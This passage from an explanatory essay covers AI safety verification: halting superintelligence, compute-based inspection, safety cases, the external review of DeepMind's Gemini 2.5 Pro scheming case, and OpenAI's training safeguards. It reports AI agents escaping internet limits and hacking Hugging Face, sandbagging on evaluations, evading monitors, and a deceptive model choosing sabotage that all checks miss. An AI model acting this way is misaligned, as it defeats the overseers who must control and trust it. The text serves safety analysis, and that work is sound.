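Removing the motive to deceive works only if people can tell whether it is gone. A trained Scientist AI would be a neural network, so people could not tell from its answers alone whether it had hidden aims.

Bengio and colleagues offer two main replies. A component called the Explainer writes out the statements behind a prediction, and the predictor gives each one a probability, so people can look for inconsistencies. Developers can also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations. They say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, although their safety argument does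 not need a full solution.

Part of the safety case becomes easier to inspect, because auditors can read the training code and data to check that no step rewards the predictor for its effects on the world. Whether such training reliably produces a system without goals is an empirical question, and so far the claim that it does rests mostly on argument rather than experiments.

### The case for not building it

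Some researchers conclude that if nobody can check a system well enough, nobody should build it yet. Neel Nanda, who doubts that interpretability can rule out deception, is nearly as pessimistic about every other way of making superintelligence safe. In his May 2025 essay he saw three options:

- People could decide not to create superintelligence.
- They could rely on earlier, less capable AI researchers to find better safety methods.
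- They could go ahead with safeguards that are not fully reliable and hope for the best.

Nanda still sees value in current safety work because he thinks imperfect safeguards would help with the powerful but less capable systems that are likely to come first. He also admits that he can't predict what thousands of AI systems doing research might discover. But people would have to trust their work, and the 2025 Scientist AI paper warns that an untrustworthy AI researcher could propose code with back doors that people can't detect. Bengio proposes using Scientist AI for this research, which works only if that system is honest.

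Going ahead with unreliable safeguards can be dangerous even if they stop 99.9% of attempts to cause a catastrophe, because a system may make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 10%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied these risks since the early 2000s, argues for a halt. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

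1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their goals directly, so a system may end up wanting something nobody chose.
2. Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and without people who could switch the system off.
3. If the system were much more intelligent than people, they could not stop it.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would get a second chance after this one.

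They therefore want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Critics can dispute how likely each of the first three steps is, and Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid the first. The fourth step is harder to dismiss, because it means even a moderate probability of failure would matter a great deal.

Bengio, too, now says that companies, governments and AI researchers urgently need to halt the advance towards more capable systems that nobody knows how to control (CBS News).

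OpenAI has taken a partial step toward not building such systems. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that "we need to pace the frontier", according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause is temporary and limited to OpenAI, which will decide when to end it.

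### Objections to a halt

The most obvious objection is competition. If one company stops, its rivals can take its customers, and if one country stops, another may gain a military advantage. So each may continue even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. Bengio and colleagues agree and conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope agreement will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. Bengio also points to governments' quick reaction to the COVID-19 pandemic, which didn't wait for a treaty. But governments could close their own schools and borders whatever others did, while a halt to AI development in one country does little if another continues.

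Enforcement is difficult too. Bengio acknowledges that models can leak and that others can copy the methods. A halt on new training would not remove existing models, and someone could keep improving them in secret.

A halt would also delay the benefits of more capable AI. If those would have included a cure for a common disease, people would die during the delay. TIME quotes Bengio's reply that a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI killed billions of people. That reply is decisive only if the danger is likely enough, and the two sides disagree about how likely it is. Bengio also says most computing power now goes into training future systems rather than using current ones for society's benefit, so a halt on training would free computing power to do much more with existing AI.

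### Verifying a halt

Governments would not agree to stop building such systems unless they could check that others had stopped. Inspectors would look for the chips and data centres needed to train an AI system, so they would not have to work out its goals.

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10^26 calculations, and a chip can do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run at the limit would take about 2.9 million days on one chip, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. With only 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years.

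Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find, and measure how much electricity a site uses. Companies and governments might lie to inspectors or split a training run between several sites. If the agreement allowed people to keep using existing models, inspectors would also have to distinguish that use from training on the same chips. These are difficult problems, but a count of chips, unlike a test of an AI system's behaviour, does not depend on whether the system recognises that it is being tested.

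The limit would need regular revision because training methods improve. If each year developers needed only a third as much computing as the year before for the same result, a system that once required 29,000 chips would need about 360 after four years. Inspectors would then have to track much smaller groups of chips, and eventually tracking chips alone might not be enough.

Governments also can't determine by counting chips when to end the halt. Before allowing a more capable system, they would need evidence that it was safe, and people would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

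## Combining imperfect evidence in a safety case

A developer who can't get enough evidence from one method can combine evidence from several in a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

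*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make for a system's safety: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A verified sandbox supports the argument from controls, and evidence from a model's activations could support the argument from trustworthiness. A developer who relies on AI advisers first needs a safety case for the advisers.

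### Claims, assumptions and defeaters

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its billing software. The safety case starts with a top-level claim, which has to specify the version of the agent, the job, the period and the harm it covers. The company might claim that version 4 of the agent, fixing bugs in this software from January to March, has at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing more than £1 million of damage.

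The company then divides this into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. Every piece of evidence depends on assumptions. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine part of the argument.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the billing software | A machine-checked proof about the isolation software | Administrators have set the permissions correctly | An auditor finds an open network connection |
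| The agent very rarely writes harmful code | 3,000 tests without a failure | The agent can't tell the tests from real work | Descriptions of its activations mention a test |
| If it does write harmful code, a probe will usually flag it | The probe flagged 90% of the harmful code that testers told the agent to write | Harmful code that the agent writes for its own reasons produces similar activations | The agent conceals a harmful change and the probe misses it |

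The argument also has to explain how the sub-claims combine. Suppose each of three sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all three, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. If any one of them is enough, the conclusion fails only when all three are false. The chance of that is one in 8,000 if the sub-claims are independent, but up to 5% if they tend to be false together.

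### Three checks that fail together

The same problem affects layers of protection. Suppose a developer uses three checks that each miss 10% of failures. If the checks are independent, 0.1% of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause defeats all three checks at once, while each still misses 10% of failures overall. In the other 95% of cases, each check must miss a share m such that

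0.05 + 0.95 × m = 0.10,

which gives m ≈ 0.053. If the checks are independent in those cases, the share of failures that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. Out of 1,000 failures, about 50 would get past all the checks instead of one. Nobody could tell this from the checks' individual records, because each one still catches 90% of failures.

| Cases in which a common cause defeats every check | Failures missed by three checks | Failures missed by four checks |
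|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

A common cause of failure that operates in only one case in 1,000 doubles the share of cases that three checks all miss. Once it operates in 1% of cases or more, a fourth check with the same weakness adds almost nothing, and the developer would do better to look for the common cause. Formal guarantees have a similar limit, because a tighter proof hardly helps if the world model it relies on is in doubt.

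Developers can look for common causes of missed failures by planting failures and running every check on each one. If they plant 100 and a common cause makes every check miss 5% of them, they would expect about five to go undetected. If the checks were independent, probably none would get past all of them. But developers can plant only failures they know how to produce, and these may not include the methods a more capable system would use.

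### What could defeat every check

A capable deceiver is the most worrying common cause, because it can choose its actions with the checks in mind. Suppose a system can think of 10,000 ways to sabotage a program, and each of three checks independently misses a tenth of them. About ten would get past all three. A system that can predict the results will choose one of those ten, so the checks will miss its sabotage every time, even though they are statistically independent. Likewise, Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two proof checkers through a different flaw in each.

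A deceptive AI system can sometimes pass several checks without predicting each one separately. If it recognises a test and behaves well, the automated scorer, the expert reviewer and the red team will all approve it for the same reason.

Shared training data can cause joint failures without any deception, for the same reason that it weakens peer prediction. If three language models review the same code and share a misconception, asking all three may be little better than asking one of them three times.

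The checks could also share a weakness if one AI system writes the programs that score the tests, set the probe's threshold and record alarms. The system might repeat an honest mistake in all three, or it might deliberately insert a weakness that it or its successor later exploits.

Combining different kinds of methods may help because defeating them takes different abilities. An AI system has to recognise a behavioural test to game it, but recognising tests doesn't help it break out of a verified sandbox. Persuading an overseer doesn't change a probe's threshold. The methods may still share administrators, computers or AI-written code, so a developer should look for overlaps between their trusted bases.

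A drawback of using different kinds of method is that they often protect against different harms. In the billing example, the proof about the isolation software can stop the agent from attacking other computers, but it does nothing about harmful code in the billing software. The proof and the probe don't protect against the same failure, so multiplying their miss rates would be a mistake.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

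In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) uses this word for AI systems that hide their true capabilities and objectives and covertly pursue misaligned goals. DeepMind did not try to prove that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if its goals were bad, and argued in two steps:

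1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how its developers have deployed it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first step depended partly on the claim that ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled human employees from causing severe harm. The evidence for the second step was the model's poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

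*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. Together they then looked for defeaters at every step, worked out how the model might cause harm, and asked whether the test results were more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false.

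The reviewers of the Gemini tests found less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities these tests measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

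DeepMind's second step also has a possible common cause of failure, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests could do badly on both sets. The two sets look like two layers of protection because either missing ability would be enough to support the conclusion. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might underperform on purpose, but Barrett and colleagues object that it offered no argument for ruling this out. Underperforming on purpose would require some situational awareness, one of the abilities the tests were supposed to show the model lacked.

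### Oversight that DeepMind assumed

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind's conclusion doesn't follow. One is that the tests are too weak to justify how much DeepMind relies on them. Another is that testing a model is not enough without evidence about how the company manages updates and resists commercial pressure. The third concerns human oversight, which Barrett and colleagues say DeepMind "asserted, not demonstrated".

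DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by employees. The reviewers found no threat modelling or examples in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. That comparison holds only if oversight of employees has worked well enough, AI systems will get at least as much oversight, and those systems resemble employees in the ways that matter.

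Barrett and colleagues dispute all three. Against the first, they point to the security company CrowdStrike, which in July 2024 released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved stealth. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. The crash was an accident, but a saboteur with the same access could presumably make a similar change and call it a mistake.

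Companies have an economic incentive to supervise AI systems less than they supervise people, and the systems can work much faster than people and produce more than anyone can read. Many copies with the same weights may fail in the same way. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers also warn that AI systems may help write the monitors, tests and logs that will later oversee AI, which would let a hostile system attack the oversight itself.

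None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caused severe harm, and the reviewers don't claim that it does. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They praise it for being unusually explicit, and DeepMind had already listed several of the doubts they raise. They criticize DeepMind for leaving those doubts unresolved, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

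### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case for deployment may come too late if a system can cause harm during training. On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

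The documentation would have to give evidence about three kinds of safeguard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, these include:

- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents review the training data and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. Developers measure how often the model recognises tests, and stop if this passes a set threshold. The automated graders can't see the model's written reasoning, so training doesn't reward the model for making that reasoning look innocent.
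- **Containment.** Developers attack their own sandboxes and the systems around them, using versions of the model from the training run, and fix the gaps they find. They store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Developers show that their monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and that a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alarm in time.

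Another staff member then writes a dissent report on any weaknesses in the safety case, with their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start the procedure for pausing every affected run.

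These requirements are sensible, and a compulsory dissent report addresses the bias that worried Barrett and colleagues. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and the people who can veto a run work for the company that wants to train the model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was using several layers of protection to depend less on any one of them. It also described testing containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems. This is a demanding test if the models try their hardest. But a deceptive model that found a gap could conceal it. OpenAI would then have a weak sandbox and a favourable test report, and containment and the evidence for it would have failed from a common cause.

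### Who judges the safety case

Someone has to decide whether to believe the finished safety case. If people can't reliably recognise deception, it seems odd to leave that decision to them. A safety case is a persuasive document, written by an organisation that usually wants to go ahead. An AI system may have helped to write it, and could leave out a crucial assumption.

People are much better placed to judge assumptions than to spot a lie in an answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers had three minutes to judge an argument from a model trained to win their approval. The DeepMind reviewers spent about four person-months on a fixed, published document, and they could divide the work, look up the sources and compare notes. They worked out that eleven tests amounted to about three without judging whether Gemini was sincere.

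Publication lets people with different knowledge and interests look for flaws, so the result depends less on any one person's judgement. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish at least the argument's structure, assumptions and limits, and to show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers. About 25 researchers who study deception expressed similar priorities at the workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). They agreed almost unanimously that any serious work on detecting deception should explain how researchers know when a model is lying, and answer the question "What would need to change about the world for your method to stop working?"

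This reply is more convincing as a defense of rejecting a safety case than of accepting one. The reviewers could object that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance even though they did not know whether Gemini had underperformed. They would have needed to know that to accept the case, and they could not have learned it by spending more time with the document, because the answer depended on facts about the model that nobody had established.

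Reviewers could ask AI systems to help, since a long safety case may contain more than people can check. But as the FAR.AI workshop noted, a method that needs a trusted model at least as capable as the one it monitors gets harder to use as capabilities increase. An AI assistant that points out a missing argument is still useful, because a person can check whether the argument is there, but its assurance that nothing is missing is much weaker evidence.

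Reviewers need enough time and the power to delay a system. A single round of comments on one model took four person-months, with little chance to question DeepMind, and companies under commercial pressure will want faster answers. Without the power to delay, reviewers may see a developer publish their objections and carry on. OpenAI has since suggested common standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

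Someone also has to decide how much harm is too much. DeepMind has said that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe, but its safety case didn't define them. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own thresholds of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Any dangerous technology needs such limits, whether or not it can deceive people.
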